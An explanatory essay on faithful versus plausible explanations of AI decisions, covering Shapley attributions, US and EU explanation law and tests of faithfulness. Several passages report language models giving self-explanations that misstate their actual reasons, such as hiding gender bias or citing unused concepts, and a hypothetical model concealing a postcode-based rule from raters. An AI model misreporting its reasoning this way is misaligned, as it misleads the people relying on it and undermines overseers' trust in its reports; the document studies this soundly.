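Computing v(S) is difficult because a model can't produce an output from only part of an input, so the unknown features need substitute values. The interventional method draws these values from the whole population, regardless of the known features, while the observational method draws them from cases that share the known values. Suppose a loan applicant has a high income and her savings are still unknown. The interventional method fills in the savings of applicants in general, and the observational method uses those of applicants with high incomes.

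Chen and colleagues use the example model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and explain its output when every feature equals 1. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution with means of 0 and variances of 1, x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₁ is independent of both. The output is 6 and the average output is 0, so there are 6 points of credit to divide among the features.

The interventional method ignores the correlation. When x₂ becomes known, its value goes from its average of 0 to 1, and the output rises by 2 regardless of which other inputs are known. The credits are 1, 2 and 3.

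Under the observational method, learning that x₂ equals 1 also raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to 0.8. If x₂ is added before x₃, the expected output rises by 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. If x₂ is added after x₃, its expected value is already 0.8, so the output rises by only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The two orders are equally likely, so x₂ gets the average, a credit of 2.4. The same steps give x₃ a credit of 2.6, the average of 4.6 and 0.6.

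If the weight of x₂ is 0 instead, the model is f = x₁ + 3x₃ and never uses x₂. The methods now divide 4 points. The interventional method gives x₂ no credit. The observational method still gives it credit, because learning x₂ before x₃ raises the expected value of x₃ to 0.8 and the expected output by 2.4. Learning x₂ after x₃ adds nothing, so its credit is the average of 2.4 and 0, which is 1.2.

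| Model | Method | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Credit for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ | Interventional | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ | Observational | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| x₁ + 3x₃ | Interventional | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| x₁ + 3x₃ | Observational | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If the model scored credit risk and x₂ were the number of store cards an applicant holds, the last row would suggest that her store cards had counted against her, but closing them all would not change her score.

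Some researchers therefore demand that a feature the model ignores always get zero credit, a condition they call the Dummy axiom. The interventional method satisfies this axiom, but because it breaks the links between features, it may run the model on applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The model's outputs for these applicants then count towards the explanation. They accurately reflect the model's behavior, but perhaps no one will ever need to know how it behaves in such cases.

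### The loan and gene experiments

Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational Shapley values on a loan model. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict defaults from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They imagined applicants who used the explanations to lower their risk. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set them to the population average one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional rankings, because the observational rankings gave some of the credit to features the model used little or not at all, and changing those had little effect.

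The result is close to guaranteed, because the experiment measures success by the model's own output, and for a linear model the interventional method ranks features by how much they move that output. It doesn't show that the applicants would have become less likely to default, and a real applicant couldn't set her age to the average. But a refused applicant is dealing with this model, so its output is the right thing to measure for her, and the experiment shows how much less a method that spreads importance across features could help her.

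In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. Because they knew which 40 genes were causal, they could check how many each method ranked near the top. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets most of its weights to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, which may include the real cause. The interventional method gives dropped genes no credit, while the observational method spreads credit across the group. The observational method ranked more of the causal genes near the top, and both methods did better than a random ranking.

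Here the Dummy axiom, which protects the loan applicant, would mislead the scientist. Many different models could fit the same data about equally well, and she isn't interested in which genes this one happened to keep.

The scientist can also train a model that reflects the data better and then explain it faithfully, instead of adjusting the explanation of a model that doesn't. Chen and colleagues trained an Elastic Net, a linear model that tends to keep correlated genes together, and explained it with the interventional method. This found more of the causal genes than the interventional method had found with the Lasso, and they judged it about as effective as using the observational method on the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the calculations for the observational method took six hours on a 2018 laptop. The experiment favours all these methods, though, because the simulated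 drug response really was a simple sum.

An auditor might use both methods. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, but the observational method gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used. If the omitted feature had been a person's race, an auditor would want to know that the model could be relying on it indirectly. Chen and colleagues note that the auditor could also learn this from the correlations.

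### Data can contradict the experts

An explanation can be true to the data and still contradict what experts expect. In the mortality model, higher blood pressure and a larger waist both lowered the predicted risk of death, and the observational method showed much the same pattern as the interventional one. Most doctors would expect the opposite. There may be good reasons for the pattern, such as the model having no data on medication, but a doctor would probably reject the explanation even though it was correct about both the model and the survey.

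The pneumonia case is similar. The marker in the corner predicts pneumonia at the two hospitals, so an observational attribution that included it as a feature could give it credit even for the second model, whose input excluded the corners of the images. The attribution would reflect a real pattern in the hospitals' data, but it would be wrong about the model, and a radiologist would find it absurd.

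The data can also misrepresent the world. Two genes may rise and fall together although only one affects the drug, and an observational attribution will credit both. This is acceptable for a scientist listing candidates to test, because her experiments will identify the causes. It would be a poor basis for telling a student what causes the disease.

### Explanations with and without a decision model

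Every case so far has involved a model whose decision someone wanted explained. Meske and colleagues propose explanations in which generative AI tells practitioners why a recommendation makes sense. They developed the proposal partly by interviewing six nursing staff in German home care and observing them at work. These explanations can accompany a conventional XAI method or stand alone, and the two uses call for fidelity to different things.

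Suppose a trainee nurse asks a language model why patients with poor kidney function often get lower doses of a drug. The answer has to be faithful to pharmacology and to her workplace's protocols, because no dosing algorithm has made a decision that the answer could misreport. How the model arrived at the answer hardly matters, provided that she or someone else can check it.

Now suppose a dosing system recommends a lower dose for one of her patients and the same paragraph appears underneath. The nurse will take it as the system's reason. If the system lowered the dose because of the patient's age, the paragraph is wrong about the system, even though its pharmacology is still correct. An explanation that accompanies a decision has to be faithful to whatever produced the decision, unless it is clearly labeled as being about something else.

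Meske and colleagues want explanations of this kind to put contextual plausibility ahead of exhaustive algorithmic detail "where appropriate". This is easy to accept when an explanation stands alone, because there is no algorithm to describe. It is riskier when the explanation accompanies a decision, because although most of the detail can be left out without harm, choosing the reason for its plausibility can do harm.

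A chatbot that recommends a dose and explains it in the same reply has made a decision, though it can look like a stand-alone source because the explanation reads like a textbook passage. A nurse who accepts the dose because the explanation sounds right is relying on the explanation as an account of how the chatbot chose the dose.

### Credit refusals in the United States

For some readers, the law has settled which standard applies. US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its details are in Regulation B and the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation.

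Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may give only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason rather than a more sensible one, even if the applicant may not see how that reason relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

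The commentary applies this demand for faithfulness to people as well as to models. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons given must be factors the officer actually reviewed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after a further look, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

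The requirement that the reasons be intelligible is much weaker. They must be specific, and the CFPB advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank asked whether it should give "insufficient income" as its reason for refusing a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. The applicant had a strong credit score and a steady income, but the bank couldn't establish that the income would continue. Insufficient income is an ordinary reason for refusing a mortgage, but the magazine advised against giving it because the applicant's income was sufficient. It also advised against "immigration status" unless that was the actual reason, and suggested wording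 such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

The same mistake is easy to make with the regulation's sample forms. The CFPB's form for refusals lists familiar reasons, such as an insufficient number of credit references, each with a space for a tick. But according to a note to the forms (reproduced by the website CustomsMobile, which last checked its copy in August 2026), ticking the closest reason isn't enough if the lender used a different one. A lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

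*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* connects these rules to the law's purposes. Legislators hoped that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. This works only if the explanations are faithful, since otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of her race and give a harmless reason. Legislators also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct errors in their records.

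These purposes can conflict even when a lender reports its model honestly. The paper examines a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to disclose. The lender replaces the applicant's values with those of an approved applicant, uses the Shapley rule to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and discloses the factors with the largest shares. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries.

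But correcting either of the linked factors would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for the applicant's use of credit were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but some penalties apply if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear among the reasons. The commentary doesn't prescribe a method, so lenders have to choose one and justify it.

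They also have to choose which approved applicant to use for comparison. Nair and colleagues illustrate their procedure with someone at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. The paper's preferred comparison is an applicant who only just passed, as in one of the CFPB's two example methods. Suppose a refused applicant has three years of credit history and has missed two payments. Successful applicants near the threshold typically have three years and no missed payments, and the best applicants have fifteen years. A comparison with the best applicants could rank her short history as the main reason for refusal, although people with the same history regularly get loans. Both comparisons describe the model accurately, but the one near the threshold is more useful to her.

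The commentary still stands, but later guidance on AI does not. The CFPB confirmed in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms, and a 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* says the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. The law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* lists three main areas of change, which are liability for disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. The duty to give reasons is not among them. Lenders can no longer look to the circulars for guidance on complex models, but they must still give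 accurate reasons.

Colorado will add a different kind of duty on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. This should help applicants whose records contain errors, but an applicant who receives several hundred items of data may not know which ones led to the refusal. The two duties work best together, since she can use the federal notice to work out which items to check.

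### Two rights in the European Union

European law requires explanations to be more intelligible. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer and Dun & Bradstreet disagreed about what that phrase meant.

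The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

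The European court therefore requires both standards, because a person must understand the decision before she can contest it. She must also know how the firm used her data before she can check that the use was lawful and correct. An explanation would fail if it misdescribed the procedure, even if it matched her expectations, or if it was faithful but only an engineer could understand it. Stating a car's age without comment would satisfy the American commentary but perhaps not the court, which would probably expect some account of how the age affected the result.

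A firm can't refuse to explain a decision just because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. The authority or court may see more of the model than the customer does. The firm may then need a detailed explanation for the authority or court and a readable one for the customer, and the two must not contradict each other.

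The other right comes from Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the Austrian case, this right doesn't depend on the decision being automated, so it can cover a loan officer who reads a score and then decides. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

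Article 86 clearly requires explanations to be intelligible. It also requires them to be faithful about the system's role, since an account of that role has to be true to be meaningful. It is less certain whether the organisation must also report why the model produced its output. The "main elements of the decision" could mean the features that drove the score, or only the considerations the loan officer weighed, including the score. An organisation that bought its model from someone else may know nothing about the features. To be safe, it should secure faithful explanations from the supplier in the contract.

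The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including most that assess people's creditworthiness. It does not cover a pneumonia detector that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the patient in the X-ray case would have to rely on other laws.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (for systems in Annex III) and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the delayed duties. A lender would be unwise to assume that it has until December 2027 to comply.

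### The cost of misleading and the cost of baffling

If the law leaves a choice, the organisation can compare the harm that each kind of explanation would do. In an invented example, a hospital expects its model to flag 1,000 patients a year. With the faithful explanation, clinicians can't make sense of 300 flags and spend an extra ten minutes on each, a total of 50 hours. With a more readable explanation, they understand all 1,000, but in 20 cases it hides a bad reason and a patient receives treatment she didn't need. The readable explanation is better only if each of those mistakes does less harm than the loss of two and a half hours of a clinician's time. An unnecessary course of antibiotics probably does more harm than that, and an unnecessary operation certainly does.

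With the same figures, the readable explanation would be the better choice if the model only decided which information leaflet a patient received. Few patients would lose much by getting the wrong leaflet, and the confusing explanations would waste 50 hours.

Misleading explanations are harder to count than baffling ones, because clinicians notice and complain when they can't understand an explanation but don't know when one has misled them. A user satisfaction survey will therefore find the 300 baffling cases and none of the 20 misleading ones. The hospital can estimate the number of misleading cases only by testing the explanations against the model. Those tests can disagree with one another, but an imperfect estimate is still better than the zero implied by the survey.

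An unintelligible explanation can also do as much harm as a misleading one. A refused applicant who receives a formula is no better able to contest the decision than one who receives a false reason, and may give up sooner. For her, and for most other readers whose decisions depend on the model, the first thing to try is putting the faithful reasons into plainer words, which makes the explanation easier to understand without making it more misleading.

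The choice also depends on whether readers can check the reasons themselves. If a radiologist sees nothing abnormal where the map points, a false explanation wastes only a few seconds of her time. A refused applicant can check whether the bank has the right figure for her income, but not whether her income was the reason for the refusal.

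## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A refused applicant can't check whether her income was the reason, but someone who can run the bank's model can enter a higher income and see whether her score improves. Most tests of faithfulness work in roughly this way. Researchers can't look up a neural network's true reasons and compare them with an explanation, so they work out what would follow if the explanation were accurate and check whether it happens.

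### Deleting the rationale or keeping only the rationale

In an invented example, a clinic uses a text model to sort patients' messages. One patient writes, "I walked the dog as usual this morning, but since lunch I have had crushing pain in my chest and I have cancelled dinner." The model gives the answer "urgent" a probability of 0.90. The explanation is a five-word rationale, "crushing pain in my chest".

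*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares several ways of testing an explanation that presents part of the input as the rationale for the model's answer, including two measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Comprehensiveness measures how much the answer's probability falls when the tester deletes the rationale, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when the tester deletes the rest of the input.

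comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Here p is always the probability of the original answer, "urgent", even if the model now prefers another one. Without the five words it falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With the five words alone it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a low score means that the words were sufficient.)

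The 0.55 shows that the output depends heavily on these words, but not that the model took them as a sign of a heart attack. Some of the fall may also come from the broken sentence that the deletion leaves, "since lunch I have had and I have cancelled dinner". The tester could estimate roughly how much by deleting other runs of five words. Hooker and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem in image models by also deleting the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and retraining, so that the gaps were no longer unusual. But retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different features.

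The 0.05 shows that the five words alone make the model almost as confident as the whole message does. It doesn't show that the model needed them, or even that it used them when it had the whole message. The table adds two versions of the message that also get a probability of 0.90.

| What else is in the message | Without the rationale | Rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
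| Little of importance | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A numb left arm, which is enough by itself | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The patient's age, which the model also needs | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In the second row, the rationale fails on comprehensiveness because the model relies on the numb arm once the chest pain is removed, although the pain may still have been one of the model's reasons. In the third row, the rationale does better on comprehensiveness than the original one, even though it leaves out something the model needed.

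Neither measure penalises long rationales. One that highlights the entire message gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so testers should compare rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%.

Feature attributions allow a stricter test because they assign each feature a number. Yeh and colleagues (2019) alter the input in many ways, use the attribution to predict how much the output should change each time, and compare that prediction with the actual change.

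infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If an attribution gives missed payments a credit of 3 points, but removing them lowers the score by only 1, the squared error for that change is (3 − 1)² = 4. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors. An infidelity of 0 means the attribution is perfect for the kinds of change the tester tried, but not necessarily for others.

### Agreement with a surrogate

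Some post hoc methods build a surrogate, a much simpler model that imitates the original on inputs close to a single case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records the original model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, counting the closest copies most. The linear model's weights are the explanation. The surrogate's local fidelity is the share of nearby inputs on which it agrees with the original model.

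local fidelity = nearby inputs on which the two agree ÷ nearby inputs tested

Suppose a bank tests a surrogate on 200 variations of a refused loan application, and the surrogate agrees with the model on 184 of them, giving it a local fidelity of 92%. If the model refuses 180 of the 200, a surrogate that always predicted refusal would score 90% and explain nothing. The bank's surrogate makes 16 errors, only 4 fewer than the 20 that this baseline would make.

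Even very high local fidelity shows only that the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs near this case, and it may do so for different reasons. If older applicants among the 200 also have longer credit histories, a surrogate that uses age will mostly agree with a model that uses length of history, and the applicant may wrongly conclude that the bank refused her because of her age. The result also depends on what counts as nearby. A surrogate that works for incomes within £1,000 of hers may fail for incomes £5,000 away, which matters if she wants to know what pay rise would get her the loan.

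### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. They made a saliency map from the intact network, then randomized its layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and made a new map at each stage. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change.

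Maps made from simple gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed much the same. Those maps largely trace the edges of objects. On a chest X-ray, such a method might outline the ribs, the heart and the border of an opacity regardless of what the network had learned, and a radiologist could easily find the result convincing.

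Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little. A method that used the weights to pick an arbitrary patch of the image would pass, because new weights would produce a new patch. The test also can't be used to evaluate individual explanations, only methods, and it doesn't work for self-explanations, since a language model with random weights writes gibberish.

### Predicting the model's answers

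A faithful explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They show a predictor a question, the model's answer and a second, slightly different question. The predictor guesses the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the model the second question and calculate the normalised simulatability gain, which measures how much the explanation improved the predictor's guesses.

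gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30% of its errors, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictor worse. Dividing by the original error rate corrects for easy cases, much as the comparison with a surrogate that refuses everybody does.

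The second question must be chosen carefully. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. If the second question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the predictor needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't provide. They therefore took most of their questions from real records, pairing cases that differed in at most two features.

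This comes closest to what people want from an explanation, but an explanation can pass and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the activity inside the company's model Claude while it added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the total and the other worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

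This self-explanation is correct arithmetic and is what a teacher would expect to read, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn its own way of adding.

A prediction test would not have caught this. Someone who believed Claude's account would correctly predict 95 for this sum and 81 for 45 + 36. Two methods that always give the same answer can't be told apart by their answers alone. Most organisations can't look inside the commercial language models they use, so researchers have mainly tested self-explanations by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes.

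### Changing the reasons a model cites

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

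They turned this comparison into a general test. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes new versions in which one concept is different or missing. The model under test answers each version 50 times. If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and q(y) is its probability after the edit, the effect of the edit is

effect = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) ÷ p(y)]

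with the sum running over the possible answers. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and it is 0 when the edit changes nothing. If a model splits its answers 90% to 10% and an edit makes them 50% to 50%, the effect is about 0.51. A concept's effect is the average over its edits. Matton and colleagues also record how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores close to 1 if it most often cites the concepts that most affect its answers.

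The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true score under the study's statistical model.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
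| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to tell which model was most faithful, and all three models are now old. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question concerned a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

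A single score can also hide how a model's explanations are unfaithful. One of the bias questions described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that they couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. The actions were as ambiguous as before, so the ambiguity can't fully explain why the models had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had trained the models to avoid such judgements about social groups.

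Across the dataset, GPT-4o's explanations more often hid this kind of caution, while GPT-3.5's more often hid social bias. An employer screening job applicants might reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a simpler test on six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered each question and cited about five clinical concepts as its key reasons. The researchers then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. A concept counted as causal if deleting it changed the answer.

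causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer ÷ concepts cited

Only 23.3% of all the cited concepts passed. Anatomy had the highest pass rate of the reported categories, at 31.8%. The rate for symptoms was 19.2%, so by this measure about four out of five symptoms that a model gave as reasons made no difference to its answer.

The true share could well be higher. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and deleting one doesn't change the answer if the others are enough, as with the chest pain and the numb arm. The test also doesn't measure changes in confidence. If deleting a concept lowered the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.55, the concept would still count as irrelevant.

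But chance could have inflated the figure. When Bolla and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times, the least consistent model, OpenBioLLM, repeated its answer only 73% of the time. If its answers varied as much in the deletion test, about 27% of them would have changed even if the deletions had no effect, which is close to its causal faithfulness score of 0.28. MedGemma repeated its answer 96% of the time and scored 0.23, so chance can't explain all of the results. They describe no control that would separate chance from the effect of the deletions, such as repeating the unedited question and counting how often the answer changes.

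The same problem affects their most surprising result, that wrong answers had a higher causal faithfulness score (0.398) than correct ones (0.212). They take this as a sign that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that a model is usually less certain when it is wrong, and any edit can change an uncertain answer.

They also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. That low overlap is less striking given that a single model's lists overlapped by only about 3% to 14% between runs. Still, a doctor who sees a different list of reasons each time she repeats a question has little basis for treating any one list as the model's reasoning.

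### What self-explanations predict

The prediction test gives a more encouraging result. Mayne and colleagues applied it to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's self-explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains of 11% to 37%.

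A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it has nothing to do with the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the best GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. In all five families, self-explanations produced a larger gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The figures support this, but the advantage is small. The substitute explanations achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain, although their writers had no access to the workings of the model being explained. Much of the gain seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer. If models mostly decide such cases in similar ways, those reasons will often be true of the model being explained,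 but they would be just as persuasive when that model decides differently.

The averages also hide bad failures. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to go straight on again.

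The gain was only 6% for moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for diabetes. Some of the shortfall comes from inconsistent answers rather than poor explanations, since a model that answers the same question differently each time can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of only 78%. The gain from its explanations was 36%. All the predictors were language models, and people may use explanations differently.

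### Training on approved explanations

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their outputs. Someone judging an explanation sees the text, and perhaps knows the right answer, but can't see how the model reached it. Suppose the clinic's model marks messages as urgent mainly because of the patient's postcode, which covers an area where many elderly people live. It could explain a correct decision by citing the chest pain or the postcode. Raters will approve of the explanation that cites chest pain, so training makes it more common. This raises expectation alignment, but the model can go on using the postcode because raters judge only what it writes.

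Imitation has a similar weakness. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model that copies human explanations may reveal little about its own process if people and language models solve the task differently.

Developers could also reward faithfulness, but a model might learn to pass the test without becoming more faithful. In one popular test, researchers insert a random word into the question. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the word. Siegel and colleagues describe an example where a person enters a building and a man sweeps the ground. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed a model's answer about whether the man was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

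A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention inserted words that did not change the answer. A model that repeats everything mentions both kinds of inserted words equally often, so it gets no credit. They still warn that a model rewarded for both human approval and faithfulness could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons.

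Another precaution is to avoid basing rewards on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

Approval and faithfulness don't have to conflict, however. If someone asks whether it is more sensible to put a turkey or an elephant in the fridge, the one natural way to decide is to compare the animals' sizes with the fridge. A model that reliably answers such questions has probably learned to use size, which is also the reason people expect. Siegel and colleagues argue that, on common-sense tasks in general, an accurate model probably faces no conflict between plausibility and faithfulness.

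Their results fit the argument. They tested 75 models on three tasks that need little specialist knowledge, and the more accurate models were also more faithful on every measure. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) similarly found that plausibility and faithfulness rose together, though it tested only six models, with 100 examples per task.

This may not hold for every task a model does well. There are at least two reliable ways to add, and Claude used one while describing the other. Likewise, an accurate pneumonia model could rely on the marker or on the opacity, but training on radiologists' explanations would teach it to write about the opacity either way.

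### When the tests disagree

Yeo and colleagues applied three tests to one set of explanations from six versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. One test inserts random words. Another measures how closely the input words that influenced the answer match those that influenced the explanation. The third makes a similar comparison inside the network by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another and observing what changes.

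On a common-sense task, the largest chat-trained version ranked first of the six on the word-insertion test but last on input-word matching. On another task, the smallest version without chat training scored 0.82 on input-word matching but −0.06 on the internal comparison, both of which are scored from −1 to 1.

Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the tests. Yeo and colleagues note that the word-insertion test counts an explanation as faithful whenever the inserted word fails to change the answer, which happened in 10% to 70% of cases for the chat models. The test therefore measures the model's robustness rather than whether its explanation is faithful. Their own internal comparison could give a false denial a high score, because the sentence "the candidate's gender played no part" draws on the words about gender, as the decision did.

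Better tests would still give conflicting results, because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a small invented model. The model has four features, A to D, and gives an input a score of 20. Removing only A lowers the score by 12, only B by 3, only C by 2 and only D by 1. The paper compares three attributions for this score, and the rationale for each is its two highest-ranked features.

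| Credits for A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

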